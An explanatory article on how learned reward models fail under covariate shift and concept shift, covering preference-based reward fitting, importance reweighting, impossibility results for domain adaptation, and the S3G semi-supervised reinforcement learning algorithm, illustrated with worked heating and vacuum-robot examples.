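# Covariate shift and concept shift in learned reward functions

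## What changes when a learned reward meets new conditions

A reward function scores how good a situation, an action or an answer is. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The program's state is the situation it faces at a given moment, and its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to earn more reward over time, so the policy comes to favour whatever the reward function scores highly, whether or not the designer wanted it.

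In a heating controller for a single room, the state is the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the hour of the day, and the actions are to turn the heating up, turn it down or leave it alone. The reward should be the comfort of the people in the room, but nobody has a formula for that. A designer could write "minus the distance from 20 degrees", but people want the room cooler at night and warmer when they sit still. They can easily say whether a particular hour was comfortable. The usual reason for learning a reward function instead of writing one is that people recognise a good outcome far more easily than they can define it. This difference is even greater with a chatbot, since nobody can write code that defines what makes an answer helpful.

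Designers collect labels, which are scores or preferences that people give to particular cases, and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers. It has to reproduce the target, which is the reward the designer would assign. The model is useful because it returns a score for any input, including inputs that nobody labelled, but this also causes the difficulty. For example, people may have rated the room in October (the labelled conditions), while the controller runs in January (the new conditions), when nobody is rating it.

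### From preferences to a reward model

One person's seven out of ten is another person's five, so many projects ask for comparisons instead of scores: which of these two hours was more comfortable? The Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, turns such choices into rewards. It assumes that the chance of preferring option A to option B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

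$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that people pick A over B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. It is 50% if the rewards are equal, about 73% if A's is higher by 1, and about 95% if A's is higher by 3.

Fitting uses the formula in reverse, to infer rewards from choices. If people choose A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting difference in reward is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Real datasets rarely repeat a pair that often, so the computer fits all the pairs at once. It uses the current reward model and the formula to compute the probability of each choice people made, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make those choices more probable.

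The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding ten to every reward changes nothing. For a chatbot, where people compare answers to the same prompt, even adding a different constant for each prompt would leave the fit unchanged. Under the formula, people also pick the worse option some of the time, so a few contradictory choices are expected and don't by themselves show that anything has gone wrong.

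### Two ways for the conditions to change

Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for the label. For the controller, $x$ is the state (or a pair of states, if people compare) and $y$ is the rating or the choice. The joint distribution of the two, which gives the frequency of every combination, splits into two factors:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

$P(x)$ describes how often each input turns up. $P(y \mid x)$ describes how likely each label is once the input is known.

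The joint distribution $P(x, y)$ can be factored as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and the choice depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, separate problems in which the input determines the label, such as credit card fraud, from problems in which the label produces the input, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. Reward labelling is like the fraud case because a person looks at a situation and then judges it.

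Covariate shift is a change in $P(x)$ alone ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable). Amos Storkey gives an example in his chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes the population's habits, and so the mix of inputs, but the risk associated with any given habit stays the same.

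Concept shift is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, so the same input now deserves a different label. Widmer and Kubat point out in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* that "mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. The same temperature can therefore count as mild in one place and not in the other.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues also illustrate both shifts with a numerical example. The input is a single number, clustered around −2 and +2, and the probability of label 1 rises steeply from almost zero to almost one as the input passes zero. To show covariate shift, they move the clusters to −1 and +1 and keep the same probability curve. To show concept shift, they use the original clusters but replace the curve with a hump centred on zero. The probability of label 1 at an input of +2 then falls from above 0.999 to below 0.001, while at −2 it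 stays close to zero. The correct label changes for half the cases, but a histogram of the inputs would look the same.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define concept shift strictly, also requiring $P(x)$ to stay fixed. They put changes in both $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ in a separate category, which they call rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Requiring a fixed $P(x)$ is awkward for reward functions because a policy in training keeps reaching states that earlier policies did not, so $P(x)$ nearly always changes. It is simpler to let concept shift cover any change in the reward an input deserves, whether or not $P(x)$ also changes.

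Both kinds of shift are distinct from their causes. One common cause is uneven selection. For example, a lender learns who repays only from the applicants it accepted, and the controller's designer gets feedback only from occupants who press a button. Another cause is that conditions change after labelling ends.

### Where the names come from

"Concept drift" is the oldest term in this family. Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data*, used it for concepts that change while a program is learning them. Their example is a fox that must revise its idea of prey when a rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. Widmer and Kubat (1996) tied the drift to a hidden context, a circumstance that affects the label but is not among the inputs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "concept shift" to replace "concept drift" and match the other names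 in their scheme. Later writers have not always kept to their definition. Webb, Lee and colleagues, for instance, use "concept shift" whenever someone applies a model to data from a different distribution than the one it was learned from, which would include covariate shift.

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira recalls in the closing chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that he came up with "covariate shift" for the title of a paper published in 2000. When someone at a workshop years later asked why it was called that, he concluded that his attempt to indicate the context had failed. He adds that statisticians had long known the phenomenon as a special case of selection bias. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper, by Cieslak and Chawla, that defines covariate shift as a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the reverse of the usual sense. "Dataset shift", which the same book introduced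 in 2009, is the umbrella term for any difference between the two joint distributions.

Some writers use "conditional shift" to mean a change in $P(y \mid x)$, as the name suggests. In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), it means that $P(x \mid y)$ changes while $P(y)$ stays the same. *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) also defines it through $P(x \mid y)$ and points out that such a change alters $P(x)$ and $P(y \mid x)$ together.

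Statisticians now use "posterior drift" for something close to concept shift. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) defines it as a possible change in the average label at each input, with the distribution of inputs held fixed. The term is not quite a synonym for concept shift, because *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019) lets the label probabilities differ between the two settings but assumes that the "true label" of each input is the same in both. According to *Transfer Learning for Classification under Decision Rule Drift* (2025), some other recent work also leaves the best guess for each input unchanged. In such cases, the shift changes how reliable the labels are.

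The most misleading name for present purposes is "reward shift", because it suggests that the target has changed. It appears in work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use it for covariate shift with a reward model that was never exactly right. They posit one fixed target, $r^*$, so there is no concept shift. The error of the reward model, $\hat r$, on any case is $\hat r - r^*$. People label answers that earlier policies wrote to one set of prompts. The policy in training then writes different answers, possibly to different prompts, and the error may be larger there. The notation adds to the confusion because $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the answer, but both are inputs to the reward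 model and $y$ is not the label.

### A changed target, a wrong model and a noisy label

Suppose in January the controller heats the room to 26 degrees, the reward model gives this a high score, and somebody complains. The complaint could have at least three causes.

The room may have become a gym, where temperatures that suited people at their desks are stifling. The designer would now assign those temperatures a lower reward than in October. This is concept shift, because the target reward for the same temperatures has changed.

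Or the room is still an office and people want what they always wanted. In October the heating never took it above 21 degrees, and within that range warmer was better. The reward model extended the trend in a straight line and scores 26 degrees above 21. The people who gave the October labels would have disliked 26 degrees too, had anyone asked them. Here the target is the same and the model has learned it wrongly. (A straight line cannot follow a target that rises and then falls, however much data it gets; statisticians call such a model misspecified.)

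The complaint may also be label noise, a slip by someone who pressed the wrong button or had a fever that day. The October labels contain slips too, which shift the fitted reward model slightly. If the slips are random, their effect shrinks as the number of labels grows.

A line of algebra keeps these apart. Write $r^*_{\text{old}}$ and $r^*_{\text{new}}$ for the target in the labelled and the new conditions, measured from the same zero point. The gap between the reward model and what the designer now wants is then

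$$\hat r(x) - r^*_{\text{new}}(x) = \big[\hat r(x) - r^*_{\text{old}}(x)\big] + \big[r^*_{\text{old}}(x) - r^*_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is model error and the second is concept shift. Noise acts through $\hat r$, so it has no separate bracket. Covariate shift changes which inputs $x$ occur, and therefore how often a large model error matters, so it has no separate bracket either.

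For a reward function, the $y$ in $P(y \mid x)$ should be the label the designer would endorse, which may differ from the button a distracted person pressed. Suppose the January occupants pressed buttons more carelessly than the October ones. The probabilities of the labels would change at every temperature, and the formal definition, applied literally, would count that as concept shift even though nobody's idea of comfort had changed.

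The three are hard to tell apart from the outside. In *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986), Schlimmer and Granger described noise as "less than perfect feedback" and drift as "concepts that change over time", and they required a learning program to determine which of the two was behind each failed prediction. Their program could at least detect that a prediction had failed. Widmer and Kubat's learner also receives the correct answer right after every prediction. A reward model in new conditions receives no correct answers, so a wrong score can go unnoticed indefinitely.

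### What counts as input

Whether a change is a covariate shift or a concept shift depends on what the reward model takes as input. Widmer and Kubat describe a system that learned to redistribute work among the machines in a computer cluster. Whether a machine was overloaded depended on how often its jobs used the disk and how much processor time and memory they needed, but the system had access only to queue lengths. The same queue length could indicate an overloaded machine under one mix of jobs but not under another, so the correct label for a given queue length changed when the mix did.

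In symbols, let $h$ be the hidden context. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h \mid x)$$

Suppose people are comfortable at 21 degrees 90% of the time when a room is used as an office and 20% of the time when it is used as a gym. If the room is a gym for one in ten of the hours at 21 degrees, the overall figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%. If it is a gym for nine in ten of those hours, the figure is 27%. The correct label for "21 degrees" changes from mostly good to mostly bad, even though the preferences of office workers and people exercising stay the same.

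If the reward model also takes the use of the room as an input, the correct rewards for "21 degrees, office" and "21 degrees, gym" stay the same. Only how often each occurs has changed, which is covariate shift. Conversely, a designer who drops an input to keep the reward model simple can turn a covariate shift into a concept shift without changing the room, the people or the labels.

Adding the date to the reward function's inputs would eliminate concept shift by definition, because any change in what people want would then count as the label depending on the date. But there would be no labels for dates after labelling stopped.

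## Why reweighting corrects one shift and not the other

An invented example of a vacuum robot with three speeds can illustrate both kinds of shift numerically. The robot stands still at speed 0, moves slowly at speed 1 and moves fast at speed 2, and speed is the reward model's only input. During the day the owner values the three speeds at 0, 2 and 1, because a stationary robot cleans nothing, a slow one cleans well, and a fast one cleans but knocks into the furniture. The labels contain no noise, so every label equals the target.

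A dirt sensor sets the robot's speed. The owner labels the robot's behaviour in a fairly clean flat, where it spends 45% of its time at speed 0, 45% at speed 1 and 10% at speed 2. The owner then moves it to a dirtier flat and stops labelling. There it spends 10% of its time at speed 0 and 45% at each of the other speeds. The owner values each speed as before, so this is covariate shift.

### Where the weights come from

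The designer wants a reward model with a small squared error in the dirtier flat. Write $\ell(x)$ for the expected squared error at speed $x$, averaged over the labels people give there:

$$\ell(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,(\hat r(x) - y)^2$$

All the labels come from the old flat, so the designer needs to express the new average through the old frequencies. Multiplying and dividing by $P_{\text{old}}(x)$ does this:

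$$\sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\,\ell(x) = E_{\text{old}}\big[w(x)\,\ell(x)\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

This is the importance-weighting identity. Reweighting counts each labelled example $w(x)$ times, where $w(x)$ is how often its input occurs in the new conditions divided by how often it occurred in the old ones. For the robot, the weights are 0.10/0.45, or about 0.22, at speed 0, 1 at speed 1, and 4.5 at speed 2.

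The identity depends on two assumptions. $P(y \mid x)$ must be the same in both flats, or the old labels would give the wrong $\ell(x)$. The division also requires overlap, meaning every input that occurs in the new conditions had some chance of being labelled.

We can find these weights without labels from the dirtier flat, by counting how often each speed occurs. Counting would not work for camera images, because hardly any image occurs twice. *Optimal Policy Adaptation Under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates $s(x)$, the probability that a case with input $x$ came from the labelled data, and uses $(1-s(x))/s(x)$ as the weight. With equal numbers of cases from the two flats, 10 of every 55 cases at speed 2 come from the old flat, so $s$ is about 0.18 and the weight is 4.5, as before.

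### Fitting a straight line

Suppose the reward model is a straight line. It is misspecified, because the target rises from speed 0 to speed 1 and then falls. Least squares chooses the line with the smallest average squared error. This line passes through the point (average speed, average reward), and its slope is the covariance of speed and reward divided by the variance of speed.

At the old frequencies the average speed is 0.65, the average reward is 1, the covariance is 0.45 and the variance is 0.4275. The slope is therefore 1.05. With the weights, both averages become 1.35, the covariance becomes −0.0225 and the variance happens to stay the same, so the slope is −0.05.

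| Speed | Daytime target | Share of time, old flat | Share of time, dirtier flat | Weight | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 2.42 | 1.32 |

The unweighted line has a squared error of 0.43 in the old flat and 1.10 in the dirtier one. Its largest error is at speed 2, where its score is 1.42 too high, and the robot now spends almost half its time at that speed. The weighted line has a squared error of 0.43 in the dirtier flat. It is off by the same amount at speed 0, but the robot is seldom at that speed. Least squares would have produced exactly this line if the owner had labelled the dirtier flat, which is what reweighting is meant to achieve.

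Reweighting cuts the error by more than half but makes the resulting behaviour worse. The weighted line is highest at speed 0, so a policy trained to maximise it would leave the robot standing in a dirty flat, for a true reward of 0. A policy that maximised the unweighted line would choose speed 2 and get a true reward of 1.

Least squares minimises the average error over the speeds the sensor sampled, but a policy that maximises reward picks the speed with the highest score, even if the sensor rarely sampled it. A sloping line is highest at one end, so no choice of weights will give speed 1, which is in the middle, a higher score than every other speed.

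Once the policy takes over from the sensor, the frequencies change again, and the weights are out of date. If the robot always stands still, the new weights are 2.22 for speed 0 and zero for the rest. Refitting with them uses only the labels at speed 0, which leave the slope of the line undetermined. (Language models raise the same difficulty, since training keeps changing the answers they write.)

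Reweighting is more dependable for evaluating a fixed way of choosing speeds. When the sensor sets the speed, the robot's true average reward in the dirtier flat is 1.35, but the unweighted line predicts 1.74. The old labels give the line's error at each speed, and the weighted average of those errors is 0.39. Subtracting it from 1.74 gives 1.35. Liu and colleagues prove that an estimator built this way is "doubly robust", meaning it is unbiased if either the reward model or the weights are accurate. Their version also corrects for differences in who received which treatment in the labelled data.

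### The cost in labels

Only 100 of the 1,000 labels from the old flat are for speed 2, but after weighting they carry 45% of the weight. Noise in them therefore has a large effect on the fit.

The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of equally weighted labels that would give an average as precise as the weighted one. If each label has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of a weighted average is $\sigma^2 \sum_i w_i^2 / (\sum_i w_i)^2$, and the variance of an ordinary average of $n$ labels is $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

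$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For the robot, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,497, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is about 400, or 40% of the labels. If the robot had spent 1% of its time at speed 2 in the old flat and 54% at speed 0, $n_{\text{eff}}$ would be below 5% of the labels.

A designer who knows nothing about the new conditions cannot compute weights. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies what ordinary least squares can guarantee in that case. In the paper's bound, the largest ratio of new to old frequency, here 4.5, divides the effective sample size. This ratio can also multiply the error from misspecification, which extra labels don't reduce.

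Consider the line that gives the three speeds scores of 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. It is wrong by 0.75 at every speed, so its squared error is 0.56 in any flat. Least squares instead chooses a line whose squared error is 0.43 in the old flat but 1.10 in the dirtier one. Amortila and colleagues propose comparing candidate models in pairs and counting only the inputs on which the two differ by more than a set amount. A candidate can then no longer make up for a large error in one place with many tiny improvements elsewhere. They prove that this removes the multiplication, but their proof assumes that the target stays fixed. The line with the constant error would still send the robot to speed 2.

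### When the model can represent the target

Shimodaira worked out when weighting helps in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the paper that introduced the term "covariate shift". He considers models fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. (Least squares is the special case in which the noise follows a bell curve of constant width.) If the model is misspecified and the sample is very large, the best weight is the ratio of new to old input frequencies. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. For moderate samples, the best weights fall between these extremes, and he selects them with a criterion that estimates the expected loss.

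*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) derives the result for correct models. At any input, the true parameters have the highest expected log-likelihood, because their advantage over any other parameters is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative. The true parameters are therefore also best on average, however often each input occurs. Reweighting cannot improve on them, and with a finite number of labels it adds variance.

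For the robot, a correctly specified model could be a table with one entry per speed. Least squares fills each entry with the average of the $n_x$ labels at that speed, and since those labels all share one weight, the weight cancels:

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,x_i = x} w(x)\,y_i}{w(x)\,n_x} = \frac{1}{n_x}\sum_{i:\,x_i = x} y_i$$

The table's values are 0, 2, 1 with or without weights. Its error is zero in both flats, and a policy that maximises it picks speed 1. Replacing the line with the table fixes the behaviour that weighting the line made worse. A neural network is far more flexible than a line, but with limited labels it won't behave exactly like the table, so weights may still help.

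The table requires the old and new inputs to overlap, but their frequencies can differ widely. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes a related argument about methods that transform the inputs so that old and new ones look alike. It argues that penalising the difference in frequencies is often wasteful, and proposes an error bound based on how far the old inputs cover the new ones.

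### The same robot at night

Now suppose the owner runs the robot in the dirtier flat at night while asleep, so there are no labels. The noise wakes people, so the target becomes 0, −2 and −4. The dirt sensor's readings don't depend on the time of day, so their frequencies are still 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45.

The table of daytime rewards, which was perfect, is now wrong by 4 at speed 1 and by 5 at speed 2. Its squared error is 0.45 × 16 + 0.45 × 25, or 18.45, and speed 1 still has the highest entry, although the robot should stand still. Reweighting with positive weights doesn't change any entry, because the weight at each speed cancels. The doubly robust estimate of the average reward is still 1.35, while the true average is −2.7.

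The weighted line does slightly better than the perfect daytime table, with an error of 18.02, and it also ranks speed 0 first. This is luck, because the line underestimates the daytime reward at speed 1 and the night target there happens to be lower than the daytime reward.

To see what reweighting is missing, write the identity for pairs of input and label:

$$E_{\text{new}}\big[(\hat r(x)-y)^2\big] = \sum_{x,y} P_{\text{old}}(x,y)\;\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\;\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\;(\hat r(x)-y)^2$$

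The true weight is the input ratio times the label ratio. Under covariate shift the label ratio is 1, so the earlier formula could leave it out. Under concept shift it differs from 1, and its numerator is the probability that people would give a certain label in the new conditions. Old labels contain no information about that probability unless the designer assumes some connection between the old and new conditions, and unlabelled inputs contain none either.

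Suppose the owner instead presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and at speed 1 would press thumbs-up 90% of the time by day and 10% at night. The correct label ratios are then 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, for a thumbs-up and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for a thumbs-down. Weighting the daytime labels by these ratios would give the right answer for the night, but computing the ratios requires the 10%, which is what the designer wanted to learn. With the noise-free scores, no weights would work, because the owner never gave speed 1 a −2 during the day and there is no such label to count more heavily.

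A classification bound in Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) also separates the two shifts. The error in the new conditions is at most the sum of the best error achievable on the old data, a term for the limited sample, the average difference between the old and new labelling functions, and the distance between the two input distributions. Unlabelled inputs help to estimate the distance between the distributions, but learning anything about the difference between the labelling functions requires labels or an assumption.

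### Two owners with identical data

The following argument shows that no method, including reweighting, can work out the night target from only the daytime labels and the unlabelled speeds.

Imagine two owners. One sleeps with earplugs and values the speeds at night exactly as by day, at 0, 2 and 1. The other is a light sleeper whose night target is 0, −2, −4. By day they give identical labels, and at night their robots record identical speeds. Any learning method therefore receives the same data from both and returns the same reward model, $\hat r$. Call the two night targets $a$ and $b$. At each speed,

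$$(\hat r - a)^2 + (\hat r - b)^2 = 2\left(\hat r - \frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2} \;\geq\; \frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

The two errors, averaged over the speeds, add up to at least half the mean squared difference between the targets, so the larger error is at least a quarter of that difference. Here the mean squared difference is 18.45, so the larger error is at least about 4.6. The same limit applies to the expected error of a randomized method.

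The reward model halfway between the targets, with scores of 0, 0 and −1.5, has an error of 4.6 for both owners. It gives speeds 0 and 1 the same score, so it doesn't help choose between the light sleeper's best speed and the other owner's.

The argument holds for any number of daytime labels and any size of network. The figure could also be worse than 4.6, because a third owner might hate the noise enough to value speed 2 at −100, and the data would still be the same. Any guarantee therefore requires an assumption about how much the target can change.

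If the designer assumes that no speed's reward changes by more than $\delta$, the daytime table has a squared error of at most $\delta^2$. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because the rewards could all be $\delta$ higher or all $\delta$ lower. These two cases differ by $2\delta$, so any table has a squared error of at least $\delta^2$ in one of them. Speed 1 leads by one point during the day, so it is certain to remain the best speed if $\delta$ is below 0.5. The light sleeper's rewards changed by up to 5, far above this limit. The designer has to set $\delta$ from knowledge of the people in the flat. Liu and colleagues also use a sensitivity analysis to check how robust their method is when concept shift accompanies covariate shift.

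### Hidden contexts and limits on change

Widmer and Kubat start from a similar impossibility. Even a program that receives the correct answer after every prediction cannot track a concept that may change in any way. In their extreme case, the right answer switches at random between "always yes" and "always no" after each example. They cite theoretical results that assume a limit on either how far a concept can move from one example to the next or how often it can change. Their own programs, called FLORA, allow changes of any size but assume that they are infrequent.

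FLORA learns only from a window of recent examples. One version, FLORA2, shrinks this window by 20% when its accuracy drops sharply or when it suddenly needs a much longer description to fit the examples, because either may indicate a change. Discarding old examples is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero, so this is also a kind of reweighting. FLORA can handle concept shift because newly labelled examples keep replacing the ones it discards.

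The robot receives no labels at night, so it can't monitor its accuracy, and a window that covers only the night contains no labeled examples. A later version, FLORA3, stores what it has learned about each context and reuses it when the context returns. That could help the robot on a second night if someone had labeled examples from the first.

### Adding the time of day

The time of day is a hidden context for the robot. If the designer adds a clock, each input becomes a speed together with "day" or "night". This turns the concept shift into covariate shift, as with the use of the heated room, with six fixed rewards: 0, 2, 1 for the day and 0, −2, −4 for the night.

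Reweighting still fails after the clock is added to the input, because the concept shift becomes a lack of overlap between the training and deployment inputs. The robot now runs only at night, so the weight for "speed 1, day" is 0/0.45, or zero. The weight for "speed 1, night" is 0.45/0, which is undefined, because the owner labeled only daytime runs. Reweighting therefore discards all of the owner's labels and has none to use for the night.

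A reward model may return a score for the night, but that score depends on the form of the model. A table has three empty entries. If the model is a line plus an extra term that applies only at night, it fits the data equally well whatever the size of that term. Fitting procedures that favor small coefficients set the term to zero, so the model gives the night the same scores as the day. The two owners still have identical data, so the minimum error remains 4.6.

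The clock does make the problem visible, because anyone who counts the examples will see many hours marked "night" and no labels for them. Without the clock, the night inputs look exactly like daytime inputs from the dirtier flat, where the daytime table was perfect.

The count also shows which labels to collect. If 1% of 1,000 labels came from the night, spread over the speeds as the robot's time is, each of them would have a weight of 100 and the effective sample size would be 10. That is very few, but a single noise-free label for speed 1 at night would be enough to tell the earplug wearer from the light sleeper. (Somebody also has to record the hour. Night labels mixed in with the daytime ones, with no times attached, would produce an average of two targets.)

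### What the impossibility theorems assume and prove

Missing overlap also explains the best-known negative results about covariate shift, which Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Domain adaptation means learning from one distribution to predict on another. In their setting, the labels are 0 or 1. The learning method can use any number of labelled examples from the old conditions and any number of inputs from the new ones, but no labels for the new inputs. The researchers ask whether the method can get close to the best rule in a given family, such as the threshold rules, which predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it.

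Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions. The first is covariate shift. The second is that the old and new inputs have similar distributions, meaning that certain regions (intervals, for threshold rules) have nearly the same probability under both. The third is that a single rule in the family has a low error in both conditions. Earlier work had shown that the second and third assumptions are together sufficient, even for a method that ignores the unlabelled inputs. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either of them. If one is missing, then for every learning method and every sample size, some labelling makes the method wrong on at least half of the new cases, with a probability of at least one half.

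The proof for the missing shared rule uses points spaced evenly along a line. The old inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the new inputs are the even-numbered points. When the points are closely spaced, every interval contains nearly the same share of the old inputs as of the new ones, so the two distributions look alike. But no point occurs in both, so covariate shift holds whatever labels the even points have. Those labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and the data would be the same. A method therefore makes the same predictions in both cases, and its two error rates add up to 1. The proof for dissimilar distributions uses the same construction inside a small interval that contains all the new inputs.

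In the heated room from earlier, this would be like having labels for 21.1 and 21.3 degrees and needing a score for 21.2. It is sensible to guess that 21.2 feels much the same, but that guess relies on comfort varying smoothly with temperature, which covariate shift alone does not imply.

The same paper gives two examples, one in which reweighting succeeds completely and one in which it fails completely. In the first, using numbers chosen for convenience, the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and their label is 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is 0. The new inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. Unweighted fitting predicts 1 below a cut-off of 0.7 and 0 above it, because that misclassifies only the top tenth of the old inputs. If covariate shift holds, the new inputs have the same labels as that top tenth, so the rule gets all of them wrong. Reweighting uses only the old labels above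 0.9, which are all 1, and gets every new input right.

If the new labels are 0 instead, the example becomes a case of concept shift. Unweighted fitting is now right about every new case and reweighting is wrong about every one, even though the designer has the same data as before. Reweighting therefore relies on the labels keeping their meaning, and if they don't, it can turn a good reward model into a bad one.

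The robot's move to the dirtier flat is not one of these worst cases, since each of its three speeds has plenty of labels. Ben-David and colleagues point out that covariate shift guarantees little when the same input hardly ever occurs twice, and formal overlap doesn't help much then. They note that giving the missing points in their examples a very small probability would not change the outcome, because a learner would need an enormous number of labels before it saw those points. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, find that the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. But in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, which are usually much easier to get than labels. For the robot at night, with no clock among its inputs, even a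 million more recorded speeds would fit both owners equally well.

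## Robots that receive rewards in some settings only

Unlabelled experience cannot show that an owner's wishes have changed, but if a designer assumes they haven't, a robot can use it to learn in settings where nobody scores it. Finn, Yu and colleagues presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for learning this way in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They credit earlier discussions of the idea to Paul Christiano and to Amodei and colleagues.

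A robot may receive rewards in some settings only, because the reward often depends on things the robot cannot measure for itself, such as the exact positions of objects or the mood of the user. Researchers can install sensors or hire a teacher in a laboratory, but a home usually has neither. Finn and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that receives rewards on closed courses and must then keep learning without them on motorways and city streets.

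### One reward for every environment

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot faces many environments. Each has a reward function, $R(s, a)$, of the state $s$ and the action $a$, and a rule for how actions change the state. The robot can gather experience in all the environments, but it sees the reward only in a small "labelled" set. The goal is a policy that earns the most reward on average across all the environments, including the "unlabelled" ones.

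Finn and colleagues assume that $R$ is the same function everywhere. If an action in a certain state has a reward of 3 in the laboratory, it also has a reward of 3 in the home. The old and new targets are therefore equal for every state and action, which rules out concept shift by definition. The environments may differ in how actions change the state, and so in which states the robot reaches. If a reward model predicts the wrong reward in the home, the cause must be model error.

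The assumption concerns the full state, so a hidden context can still cause concept shift. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target whose position differs between environments. The reward network would face concept shift in this task if it did not receive a picture of the scene.

Finn and colleagues also write that they are "not concerned with large, systematic domain shift", because the labelled and unlabelled environments come from the same distribution. Their experiments include larger shifts than this suggests. In one task, the robot must get around an obstacle that is always 0.2 units high in the labelled environment and always 0.5 in the unlabelled one.

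### How S3G works

The algorithm, semi-supervised skill generalization (S3G), begins with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled environments. The training objective includes a bonus for randomness, so the policy keeps using several routes if they are about equally good. S3G then records runs of this policy and treats them as demonstrations.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations and infers a reward function that would explain them. The demonstrations normally come from a human expert, but here they come from the robot itself. S3G assumes that a run $\tau$, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, has the probability

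$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the run and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible runs. A run with one more point of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. (For a choice between just two runs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.)

The robot now moves to the unlabelled environments, where S3G alternates between two steps. The first adjusts a reward network, $\tilde R$, to make the demonstrations more probable. The logarithm of a demonstration's probability is $\tilde R(\tau) - \log Z$, so training raises the demonstrations' scores and lowers those of other runs to keep $Z$ small. Because $Z$ sums $e^{\tilde R}$ over all possible runs, it can't be computed directly. S3G estimates it from the demonstrations and the policy's latest runs, dividing each run's $e^{\tilde R}$ by the probability of that run under the policy that produced it. This is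 importance weighting again, used here to estimate a sum rather than to transfer labels to new conditions.

The second step trains the policy to increase $\tilde R$ in the unlabelled environments, again with a bonus for randomness. The new runs go into the next estimate of $Z$, the network lowers its scores for whatever still differs from the demonstrations, and the policy trains on the revised scores. The numerical rewards from the labelled environments affect this loop only through the behaviour they produced.

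### Success rates, and why S3G can beat the oracle

Finn and colleagues compared S3G with three alternatives in simulation. The ordinary policy trains only in the labelled environments. Reward regression fits a network to the reward labels, then uses its scores to train a policy in the unlabelled environments. The oracle receives the true reward in every environment. The tests covered a range of conditions, including the labelled and unlabelled environments.

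| Task | Labelled | Unlabelled | Ordinary policy | Reward regression | S3G | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get around an obstacle | height 0.2 | height 0.5 | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach a target with a two-link arm | arm mass up to 70 | arm mass up to 7,000 | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Jump a wall (half-cheetah robot) | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, where the arm worked from a camera image, the ordinary policy succeeded 69% of the time, S3G 92% and the oracle 100%. S3G beat the ordinary policy in all four tasks.

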